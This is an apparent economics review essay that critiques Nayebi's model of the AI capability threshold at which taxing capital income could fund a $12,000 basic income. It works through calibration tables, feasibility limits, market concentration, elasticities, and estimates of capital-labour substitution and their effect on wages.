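R = (γβ)^(1−ρ)·(A·K/Y)^ρ

This share rises with γ if the capital-output ratio, K/Y, stays the same. Nayebi sets K/Y to its long-run value, which depends only on saving, depreciation and technical progress.

Running costs take a fraction c of capital income, and the state receives a fraction Θ of what remains. Public revenue is therefore Θ(1 − c)R as a share of GDP. If the transfer costs a fraction b of GDP, the state can pay for it when

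Θ(1 − c)R ≥ b

Substituting for R and solving for γ gives the threshold. With the terms rearranged, Nayebi's formula is

γ\* = (1/β)·(b/(Θ(1 − c)))^σ·(A·K/Y)^(1−σ)

The fraction b/(Θ(1 − c)) is the share of national income that capital must earn to fund the transfer.

### The central calibration

| Parameter | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer, b | 0.11 | $12,000 a year for each US adult, or about $3.1 trillion |
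| Public capture, Θ | 0.145 | Effective federal corporate tax rate of 13% to 16% |
| Running costs, c | 0.60 | A report on OpenAI's gross margin |
| Automated tasks, β | 0.42 | Share of business tasks that survey respondents expected to be automated by 2027 |
| Elasticity, σ | 0.66 | Midpoint of US estimates from 0.45 to 0.87 |
| Saving, s | 0.22 | US investment as a share of GDP |
| Depreciation, δ | 0.056 | US private fixed assets |
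| Technical progress, g | 0.011 | Official productivity projection |
| Productivity, A | 1.068 | Official index for 2024, with 2017 set to 1 |

These values give a capital-output ratio of 3.28. At γ = 1, capital earns 14.1% of income, and the state collects 5.8% of that, or 0.8% of GDP. To raise 11% of GDP, capital's share would have to be 13.5 times as large. Since the share is proportional to γ^1.515, γ must reach 13.5^0.66, or 5.6.

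If the state captured 33% of capital income instead of 14.5%, the threshold would fall to 3.2. Nayebi describes this as halving the threshold, but the reduction is closer to two-fifths.

Nayebi estimates when AI would pass the threshold by starting from γ = 1 in 2025. If capability doubles every year, it passes the threshold by about 2028. The date moves to 2031 if doubling takes two years, 2038 if it takes five and 2052 if it takes ten. Nayebi bases this range of doubling times on three measures that grow at very different rates. The length of software tasks that AI can complete had been doubling every seven months, the speed of AI chips every 2.3 years, and a measure based on prediction errors in language models about every nine years. None of the three is a measure of γ, which concerns productivity across all automated tasks.

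The threshold also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. A productivity index has no natural starting level, and setting it to 1 in 2024 instead of 2017 would lower γ\* from 5.6 to 5.4. The model's starting capital share of 14% is a larger problem. Korinek and colleagues put labour's share of US income at 60%, which leaves 40% for capital. Choosing units of capital that make the model start from 40% would lower γ\* to 2.8.

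### Countries with different tax rates

Nayebi proves that if two countries differ only in Θ, the one with the higher Θ can fund the transfer with less capable AI. The table applies the formula to the standard corporate tax rates of five other countries that Nayebi considers, with US values for everything else.

| Country | Θ | Threshold γ\* | Share of income capital must earn |
|---|---|---|---|
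| United Arab Emirates | 9% | 7.6 | 306% |
| United States | 14.5% | 5.6 | 190% |
| Singapore | 17% | 5.0 | 162% |
| Sweden | 20.6% | 4.4 | 133% |
| Norway | 22% | 4.2 | 125% |
| Japan | About 30% | 3.4 | 92% |
| United States with a higher public share | 33% | 3.2 | 83% |

The comparison favours the other countries, because the US figure is what companies actually pay, while the others are official rates before deductions and avoidance. But tax rates understate the public claim in countries whose governments own a lot of capital. Norway, Singapore and Abu Dhabi all have large state investment funds.

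### Why the central case is impossible

The last column shows a problem with most of these thresholds. Capital's share of income cannot exceed 100%, so the state can fund the transfer only if

Θ(1 − c) ≥ b

In the central case, Θ(1 − c) is 0.145 × 0.4 = 0.058, far below 0.11. Even if owners received all of GDP, the state would collect 5.8% of it. Only Japan and the case with a 33% public share pass this test.

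The formula still gives an answer because it holds K/Y at 3.28 however high γ rises. Under the production function, however, capital's share reaches 100% at γ = 3.65, and at higher γ no combination of capital and labour produces a ratio as low as 3.28.

The model's equations imply that at γ = 5.6, a unit of capital can produce at most 0.088 units of output a year, however many people work with it. Saving 22% of that output replaces 1.9% of the capital stock each year, while 5.6% wears out. Capital and output would therefore shrink, and ordinary technical progress would take about a century to stop the decline. The economy would not settle in the state for which Nayebi calculates the threshold.

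Changing the production function would not make the central case feasible, because the required capital share of 190% (11% divided by 5.8%) depends only on the size of the transfer, the public share Θ and running costs. With running costs at 60%, Θ would have to be at least 27.5%. With running costs at 20%, the lowest value Nayebi considers, the current US rate would be just high enough, but capital would still have to earn 95% of all income.

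With the central values and capital's share at 40%, the state would collect 2.3% of GDP, enough for a smaller transfer of about $2,500 a year per adult. That assumes all the revenue would go to the transfer, although governments already spend corporate tax revenue on other things.

### Fewer AI suppliers

Nayebi also asks how competition affects the threshold. Suppose that n identical companies supply AI capital, and each chooses how much to supply given what the others are supplying. Economists call this Cournot competition. The fewer the companies, the more each gains by holding back supply to keep the price up. Profit as a share of sales is then

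1/(nε)

where ε is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. Nayebi sets ε to 1 and adds the profit to the income from which the state takes its share, which lowers the threshold. The table uses the central values.

| Number of AI suppliers | Profit, as a share of GDP | Threshold γ\* | Other capital income needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.4 | 90% |
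| 2 | 50% | 4.5 | 140% |
| 3 | 33% | 4.9 | 156% |
| 5 | 20% | 5.2 | 170% |
| 10 | 10% | 5.4 | 180% |
| Very many | 0% | 5.6 | 190% |

Most of the increase occurs between one and five suppliers. Nayebi concludes that concentrated markets make a transfer easier to fund, but does not recommend monopoly, which can also leave customers dependent on one company or shut them out.

The feasibility limit still applies to this result, because profit and other capital income must add up to 190% of GDP whatever the number of suppliers. With one supplier, profit alone equals GDP. If ε were 0.5, which is within the range of estimates that Nayebi cites, a monopolist's profit would be 200% of GDP.

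These figures are high because Nayebi applies the AI industry's profit margin to the whole economy. If five AI companies had combined sales of 10% of GDP and earned a 20% margin, their profit would be 2% of GDP, not 20%. The state's 5.8% share of that profit would be about 0.1% of GDP.

The result is also worded as if the government captures all the profit, but in the equation the government receives only Θ(1 − c) of it. If the government did take all the profit, and profit were 1/n of GDP, a market with nine or fewer suppliers would fund the whole transfer at any level of AI capability.

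### More capable AI lowers output

Another problem with the cases that pass the feasibility test is that raising γ in Nayebi's production function reduces output from the same capital and labour. A higher γ increases the sum inside the brackets, but the exponent outside, 1/ρ, is negative, so a larger sum means less output.

In an economy with 100 tasks, of which machines do 42, doubling γ has the same effect as adding 42 essential tasks that only machines do. The same machines must then cover 84 tasks, so each task gets half as much capital, while people still do the other 58. At γ = 5.6, machines would be doing 234 tasks. Jones and Tonetti note that when tasks are complements, adding new ones can easily reduce output.

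Nayebi's γ and ordinary automation both spread capital more thinly, but only ordinary automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks. Aghion and colleagues show that such automation raises output if each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labour.

The next table compares three kinds of improvement, each starting from the central calibration with the amounts of capital and labour fixed. Output starts at 100, of which capital earns 14.

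| Improvement | Output | Capital's share | Capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ doubles, as in Nayebi's model | 64 | 32% | 20 |
| Machines become twice as productive at their existing tasks | 109 | 10% | 11 |
| Machines do 84% of tasks instead of 42% | 350 | 77% | 268 |

A firm would have no reason to adopt the improvement in the first row, because it could produce more with the same inputs by not using its AI.

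In the long run output falls even further, because a poorer economy saves less and its capital stock shrinks. The table shows this for a 33% public share, with technology and the workforce held at their starting levels and capital adjusting until K/Y returns to 3.28.

| γ | Capital's share | Public revenue, share of current GDP | Output, start = 100 | Public revenue, same units as output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
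| 1 | 14% | 1.9% | 100 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 26% | 3.4% | 75 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 40% | 5.3% | 49 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 74% | 9.8% | 10 | 0.9 |
| 3.2 | 83% | 11.0% | 4 | 0.5 |

At the threshold of 3.2, state revenue can fund the required transfer of 11% of GDP, but mainly because GDP has fallen by 96%. Paying out 11% of GDP would have given each adult $12,000 a year at the start, but gives about $500 after the fall.

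### If capability multiplies capital

The second row of the table of improvements is the usual way to represent better machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, call it the deepening of automation, meaning that machines become more productive at tasks they already do. This matches how Nayebi defines γ in words. In the production function, γ then multiplies K instead of β:

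Y = A(β^(1−ρ)·(γK)^ρ + (1 − β)^(1−ρ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Output now rises with γ, but capital's share of income falls, as it does when capital accumulates and σ is below 1. In the central calibration, with the capital stock held fixed, even infinitely productive machines would raise output by only 34%, and capital's share would fall towards zero.

The history of computers fits this pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously.

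In this version, if a transfer is unaffordable at the start, better machines never make it affordable. Suppose the state took all capital income and machines cost nothing to run. At γ = 1, capital earns 14% of income, so the state could afford the 11% transfer. With K/Y held at 3.28, it could no longer do so once machines became about 60% more productive, so the transfer threshold would be an upper limit on capability.

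When tasks are complements, automating more of them raises capital's share. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that this reduces labour's share whatever the value of σ. A threshold in β, the share of tasks that machines do, would therefore make more sense than a threshold in γ. In the third row of the table, capital's share rises to 77% and output also rises. Capability still matters because machines have to become good enough to take over new tasks, but once they have done so, further improvement raises labour's share.

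### Nayebi's reasons, and the worst case

Nayebi chose the unusual specification because multiplying capital by γ would dampen the effect of capability when tasks are complements. Nayebi interprets multiplying β as AI letting robotic tasks "replicate faster", which mimics an increase in the fraction of tasks that machines do.

The imitation is incomplete because a real increase in that fraction would also leave fewer tasks for people. Including this effect would remove the fall in output in the example above. It would also limit the process, because machines cannot do more than 100% of tasks.

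Nayebi holds β fixed to ask whether a country could afford a basic income if AI destroyed jobs and no new ones appeared. In the later version, Nayebi calls this assumption "a stress test for policy" rather than a forecast, and argues that if a transfer is affordable even then, it must be affordable in an economy that creates new work.

People need the transfer most when there are no new jobs, but assuming no new jobs also makes the transfer easier to fund from capital income. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that new tasks for people raise labour's share of income, which lowers capital's share. An economy with many new jobs would therefore need the transfer less and collect a smaller fraction of its GDP from capital. It could make up the difference by taxing wages, but Nayebi's model leaves wage taxes out.

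The central calibration has a similar difficulty. Capital would have to earn nearly all income before the state could collect even 5.8% of GDP in capital revenue. By then, the state would have lost nearly all its revenue from wage taxes and would need some of the capital revenue to replace it.

### How much would the state have to capture?

The relationship between capital income and public revenue doesn't depend on how AI enters production. For a given capital income, the state collects more if Θ is higher or running costs are lower. Calculating the public share that a transfer would need therefore doesn't require γ.

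How capable AI must be depends on whether the transfer keeps pace with GDP. A transfer fixed at 11% of GDP grows with the economy. One that stays at $12,000 after inflation takes a smaller share of GDP as the economy grows, so it becomes easier to fund. The table shows the Θ needed for each, with running costs at 60%. The second row uses the extreme scenario for 2030 from Korinek and colleagues, in which labour's share falls to 45% and GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI. The last two rows are illustrations.

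| Capital's share of income | GDP, relative to no AI | Θ needed for $12,000 per adult | Θ needed for 11% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 69% | 69% |
| 55% | 132 | 38% | 50% |
| 75% | 200 | 18% | 37% |
| 100% | 300 | 9% | 28% |

At the current US rate of 14.5%, a $12,000 transfer would require GDP to be at least 1.9 times its level without AI, even if capital earned all of GDP. If capital earned 55%, GDP would have to be about 3.4 times that level. Both increases are large, but unlike the central threshold, they are possible.

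The required Θ would also be lower if the state could tax the suppliers that receive much of what AI companies spend on running costs.

Nayebi suggests several ways to raise Θ without nationalising AI companies. Governments could:

- collect royalties on scarce computing capacity, or licence fees;
- buy shares in AI infrastructure;
- put AI-related revenue into a public wealth fund;
- require companies to disclose where they earn their AI income, so that existing taxes are harder to avoid.

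Θ is the fraction the state receives, which may be much less than the official tax rate. Companies can shift profits abroad through royalties and cloud contracts, and high taxes may discourage them from investing. With a 33% rate and 60% running costs, the state could afford the 11% transfer only if capital earned at least 83% of income. If a sixth of the taxable income escaped tax, capital would have to earn all income.

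Attempts to capture more revenue can also raise running costs. Nayebi compares running costs of 50% and 75%, where the higher figure represents heavier oversight and bureaucracy. If the state raised Θ from 14.5% to 33% and running costs stayed at 50%, its revenue would rise from 7.3% of capital income to 16.5%. If raising Θ pushed running costs to 75%, revenue would rise to only 8.3%.

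## How should the signs and elasticities be read?

A higher saving rate lowers the take-off threshold, m\*\*, but raises Nayebi's transfer threshold, γ\*. Faster depreciation does the reverse. Raising the saving rate from 22% to 33% lowers m\*\* from 0.33 to 0.18 but raises γ\* from 5.6 to 6.4. Raising depreciation from 5.6% to 8.4% raises m\*\* from 0.33 to 0.61 but lowers γ\* from 5.6 to 4.9. It would be careless to conclude from this fall in γ\* that machines that break sooner would bring a basic income closer.

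The results are consistent because the take-off threshold depends on whether capital can keep growing, while the transfer threshold depends on capital's share of national income.

### Why more capital can earn a smaller share of income

Capital's share of income is the return on capital multiplied by the capital-output ratio. More saving raises the ratio but lowers the return, because each unit of capital has less labour to work with. In the CES function, a 1% rise in the ratio lowers the return by 1/σ percent. At Nayebi's σ of 0.66, the return falls by 1.5%, so capital's share falls by about 0.5%.

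More capable AI then has to make up the loss. In Nayebi's production function, a 1% rise in γ raises capital's share by 1/σ percent, which is again 1.5%. Restoring the share therefore takes a rise in γ of about 0.34%. In general, the elasticity of γ\* with respect to saving is

1 − σ

When σ is 1, saving has no effect on γ\*. When σ is above 1, the sign flips. At σ = 2, for example, saving 1% more would lower γ\* by 1%.

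Depreciation works through the same ratio in the opposite direction. Its elasticity is −0.28 rather than −0.34 because replacing worn-out capital accounts for only 84% of what saving must cover. The other 16% makes capital grow in line with technical progress.

In the take-off model, by contrast, the return on capital stops falling once owners use machine workers, so more saving always lowers m\*\*. The elasticity of m\*\* is −1/(1 − α) for saving and +1/(1 − α) for depreciation, or −1.5 and +1.5 when α is 1/3.

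The signs therefore conflict because they rest on different assumptions about technology. Nayebi assumes that σ is below 1, while Trammell and Korinek assume that machine workers are perfect substitutes for people. If machines became good enough substitutes to drive a take-off, more saving would raise capital's share of income, and Nayebi's sign would no longer apply.

### Does lower saving make a transfer easier to fund?

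Nayebi concludes that lower saving "relaxes" the constraint on funding a basic income. This is true of a transfer set at 11% of GDP, but lower saving also reduces GDP.

Suppose the state receives 33% of capital income, running costs are 60%, and γ equals the resulting threshold of 3.2, so capital earns 83% of income. If the saving rate then drops from 22% to 20%, the threshold falls by 3%. Public revenue rises from 11.0% to 11.6% of GDP, so the state can afford the transfer with a little to spare.

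With technology and the workforce unchanged, however, long-run output falls by 43%. The state collects 40% less in real terms, and a transfer of 11% of GDP buys 43% less. Output is this sensitive because capital earns most of the income. Losing capital therefore reduces output almost in proportion, which reduces saving again. The whole fall would take many decades.

At the model's starting point, however, capital earns only 14% of income. Cutting the saving rate by a tenth, to 19.8%, would then lower long-run output by 1.8% but raise total capital income by 3.7%, because capital would become scarcer and earn a higher return. Lower saving raises capital income only while capital's share of income is below 1 − σ, or 34%. With running costs at 60%, funding the transfer requires a capital share above 34% unless the state captures more than 81% of capital income. At lower rates of public capture,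 less saving makes the transfer more affordable only when it is measured as a share of output, which would itself be smaller.

Nayebi also argues that a fixed saving rate probably overstates γ\*, because households that choose how much to save may save less. The paper's condition guarantees this only if households are so impatient that they require a yearly return of at least 25%. If they require 4% after depreciation, as in the earlier examples, they would hold capital worth 8.7 years of output and save 49% of their income at the transfer threshold, where capital earns 83% of income. Leaving technical progress aside, this raises γ\* from 3.4 to 4.5, so a fixed saving rate can also understate the threshold.

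### The signs across four thresholds

The table shows the direction of each effect. The adoption column compares economies after their capital stocks have adjusted, and the transfer column applies when σ is below 1.

| Change | Adoption, m\* | Take-off, m\*\* | Breakaway | Transfer, γ\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone saves more | Lower | Lower | Closer | Higher |
| Only workers save more | Lower | No change | No change | Slightly higher |
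| Capital wears out faster | Higher | Higher | Further away | Lower |
| Running costs use up more capital income | Higher | Higher | Further away | Higher |
| The state takes more capital income and citizens consume it | Higher | Higher | Further away | Lower |
| The state takes more and reinvests as much as owners did | No change | No change | No change | Lower |

If σ were above 1, the first three signs in the transfer column would reverse. The other three would stay the same, because running costs and public capture change how much of capital's income reaches the state.

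Some entries extend the original models. For example, Edhan and Hellman's model includes no running costs. Nayebi's model has a single saving rate, so the entry for workers' saving assumes that the overall rate is an average weighted by income. Workers earn little of the income at the transfer threshold, so their saving has little effect there.

Each sign also depends on what the calculation holds fixed. The adoption threshold m\* is αL/((1 − α)K), which contains the capital stock but not the saving rate. If everyone started saving 10% more, m\* would at first stay at 0.064, then fall to 0.056 as capital accumulated. The first half of that fall would take about 19 years. The elasticity of m\* with respect to saving is zero at a given capital stock and −1.5 across steady states.

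When owners and workers have separate saving rates, the elasticity of −1.5 splits between the two rates according to where saving comes from. In the economy where owners save 40% of capital income and workers save 13% of wages, the elasticity of m\* is −0.9 for the owners' rate and −0.6 for the workers' rate. The elasticity of m\*\* is −1.5 for the owners' rate and zero for the workers' rate.

Breakaway has to be measured differently, because the surplus of non-wage saving over the cost of automation is zero at the threshold, and a percentage change from zero is undefined. Edhan and Hellman instead hold the existing stocks fixed and calculate the change in the surplus in units of output. In the earlier example, where output is 100, a 1% increase in artificial labour adds 0.053 to non-wage saving.

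The share of work income that artificial labour must earn still has an elasticity. In the same example, this share is 60%. Raising all the saving rates by 1% lowers it to 58.9%, an elasticity of −1.8. A 1% rise in the cost of automation, perhaps because machines wear out faster, raises it to 61.1%.

For the transfer threshold, Nayebi holds fixed the transfer as a share of GDP, the share of tasks open to machines and the level of technology, but lets the capital-output ratio respond to saving and depreciation.

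### Derivatives, elasticities and percentage points

Researchers can report a parameter's effect on the threshold in three ways. A derivative is the change in the threshold per unit change in the parameter, and an elasticity is the percentage change in the threshold per 1% change in the parameter. The third way uses changes in percentage points, which are usually the concern in policy debates. The table gives all three for γ\* at Nayebi's central calibration, where γ\* is 5.6.

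| Parameter | Central value | Derivative | Elasticity | Effect of one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer as a share of GDP, b | 11% | 33 | 0.66 | +5.9% |
| Public capture, Θ | 14.5% | −25 | −0.66 | −4.3% |
| Running costs, c | 60% | 9.2 | 0.99 | +1.7% |
| Share of tasks open to machines, β | 42% | −13 | −1 | −2.3% |
| Saving, s | 22% | 8.6 | 0.34 | +1.5% |
| Depreciation, δ | 5.6% | −28 | −0.28 | −4.6% |

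The derivative of −25 for Θ is the slope per unit, and one unit is 100 percentage points. A rise of one percentage point in Θ therefore lowers γ\* by about 0.25, from 5.6 to 5.3, or 4.3%. The elasticity of −0.66 applies to a much smaller step, because a 1% increase in Θ from 14.5% is only 0.145 percentage points.

In the first version of the paper, Nayebi confuses these measures, presenting the derivatives under the heading of elasticities and concluding that a one-point increase in public capture, Θ, or an equal cut in operating costs, lowers the required capability "one-for-one". By the paper's own formula, the required capability falls by about 4% for the increase in Θ and 1.6% for the cut in operating costs. The current version omits the "one-for-one" sentence.

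The choice of measure also changes which parameter looks most important. Depreciation has the smallest elasticity in the table but one of the largest effects per percentage point, because one point is an 18% increase in a rate of 5.6%. Running costs have a large elasticity but a small effect per point, because one point is a small relative change from their starting value of 60%.

The range over which each parameter might plausibly move is a better guide to its importance. Nayebi finds that running costs between 50% and 75% give thresholds from 4.8 to 7.6, while values of σ between 0.45 and 0.87 give thresholds from 4.9 to 6.4. Raising Θ to 33% lowers the threshold to 3.2. Public capture and running costs both matter a great deal, and they can offset each other. If collecting one more point of capital income raised running costs by 2.6 points, the state would gain nothing.

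Elasticities can be misleading for large changes. Doubling Θ multiplies γ\* by 2^(−0.66), which reduces it by 37%, not 66%. The elasticity for running costs, σc/(1 − c), also rises with c, from 0.17 when running costs are 20% to 2.6 when they are 80%. Raising running costs from 60% to 80% increases γ\* by 58%, almost twice the increase predicted from the elasticity at 60%.

The central calibration would require capital income to exceed GDP, but the elasticities do not depend on that. They are the same when the state captures 33% of capital income, which is feasible.

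### How large is σ?

The signs on saving and depreciation in Nayebi's model depend on σ being below 1. Economists usually estimate σ by comparing capital per worker with wages relative to the cost of capital.

Technical progress makes this comparison difficult. Suppose that relative wages and capital per worker both rise by 2% a year. If technology hasn't changed, σ must be 1. But if technology also makes workers 2% more productive each year, the same figures fit any value of σ, because productivity growth accounts for any change in relative wages that substitution doesn't explain. Researchers therefore need either an assumption about technology or data in which costs changed for reasons unrelated to technology.

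Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combined 2,419 US estimates from 77 studies. They put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87, and attribute the differences among the estimates mainly to how each study models technical progress. Nayebi takes σ from this review.

A larger review points to a lower value. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. They argue that publication bias inflates this average. An estimate from noisy data must be large to be statistically significant, so if researchers prefer to report significant results, the largest published elasticities will tend to come from the noisiest studies. Correcting for this pattern lowers the average to 0.5.

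Gechert and colleagues then give more weight to studies that compare industries rather than countries and that use data on the return to capital as well as wages. Their preferred estimate is 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6. Unlike Knoblach and colleagues, they find that assumptions about technical progress make little systematic difference. Both teams still reject a value of 1, so the evidence on capital as a whole supports Nayebi's sign.

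The implications of these estimates for the level of γ\* are less clear. The table uses a public share of 33% and keeps Nayebi's other values. In the last column, the units of capital are set so that, for every value of σ, capital initially earns 40% of income, close to its actual US share.

| σ | Basis | Elasticity of γ\* with respect to saving | γ\* in Nayebi's units | γ\* if capital starts at 40% of income |
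|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Gechert and colleagues' preferred estimate | 0.70 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | Their average after correcting for publication bias | 0.50 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.66 | Nayebi's central value | 0.34 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.87 | Top of Knoblach and colleagues' range | 0.13 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

A higher σ lowers the threshold in the column that uses Nayebi's units, but raises it in the column where every case starts from the same capital share. In Nayebi's units, a higher σ also raises capital's initial share of income, from 0.3% when σ is 0.3 to 31% when σ is 0.87, so the share has much less far to rise. When the starting share is held fixed, the main effect of a higher σ is that each increase in γ adds less to capital's share, which raises the threshold.

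Nayebi acknowledges in the first version of the paper that the sign of σ's effect depends on the calibration, but part of that dependence comes from an arbitrary choice of units. Estimates of σ have a similar problem. Gechert and colleagues find that elasticities are typically about 0.3 lower in studies that measure the production function relative to a common starting point than in other studies.

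### Why past estimates may not apply to AI

Historical elasticity estimates mostly cover buildings, vehicles and equipment that people operate. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, notes that direct estimates of substitution between AI and labour are scarce. Yango cites a newer US estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) also cites this estimate but cautions that it concerns traditional capital.

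*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that an elasticity for the whole economy may differ substantially from those for individual firms. The economy-wide figure also combines too many kinds of capital to be informative about AI. For example, a delivery company might need one van per driver but also be able to replace the driver with software, so an estimate that combines vans with software would describe neither relationship well.

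The σ in Nayebi's model measures substitution between tasks, not directly between capital and labour. The two elasticities are equal only while the set of automated tasks stays fixed. When wages rise, firms may buy more machines for tasks already automated, and they may also automate new ones. Historical data include both responses, so an estimate of 0.66 for capital and labour is compatible with a lower elasticity between tasks, such as Jones and Tonetti's 0.3.

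### When more AI raises wages

The results of Yango's model can depend heavily on which elasticity an estimate describes. Firms combine physical capital with work done by people and AI, much as in Edhan and Hellman's model, and the wage formula is the same. With physical capital and working hours fixed, a 1% increase in AI capital changes the wage by (1/σ − α)·q percent, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between people and AI and q is AI's share of the income from work.

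Yango sets σ to 2 and α to 0.33, and the model implies a q of 20.6%. A 10% increase in AI capital then has these effects:

| Quantity | Change |
|---|---|
| Output | +1.38% |
| Wage | +0.35% |
| Labour's share of income | −1.03% |
| Rental income per unit of AI capital | −4.65% |

Labour's share of income falls whenever σ is above 1, but the wage falls only when σ is above 1/α, or about 3. When σ is between these values, workers earn more while receiving a smaller share of output. A falling labour share is therefore not evidence that automation has reduced wages.

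Yango argues that AI would reduce wages only if σ were implausibly high, because estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are well below 3. But those estimates may be better evidence about a different parameter, the elasticity between physical capital and work of either kind. Yango's main model sets this second elasticity to 1. In a more general version that allows other values, the wage rises only if σ is below the second elasticity divided by physical capital's share of income.

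The next table uses that version, with σ still at 2 and the same income shares. The thresholds in the last three rows come from Yango, and the other figures follow from the same formula.

| Elasticity between physical capital and work | Value of σ above which AI lowers wages | Wage change from 10% more AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.3% |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | +0.2% |
| 1 | 3.0 | +0.4% |
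| 1.2 | 3.6 | +0.5% |

Yango acknowledges that AI reduces wages in this setting if the second elasticity is below about two-thirds. Gechert and colleagues' estimates are below that level, as is much of Knoblach and colleagues' range. If those figures describe how physical capital combines with work, the evidence Yango cites for rising wages instead suggests that AI reduces them. As in Edhan and Hellman's model, wages would rise in every row if physical capital grew as fast as AI.

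In Yango's full simulations, capital can adjust and people save for retirement. A small, temporary improvement in AI raises wages by 0.03% and the real interest rate by 0.08%, as investment shifts from physical capital to AI. An increase in life expectancy also raises wages, by up to 0.14%, but lowers the interest rate by about 0.2%, because people save more for a longer retirement.
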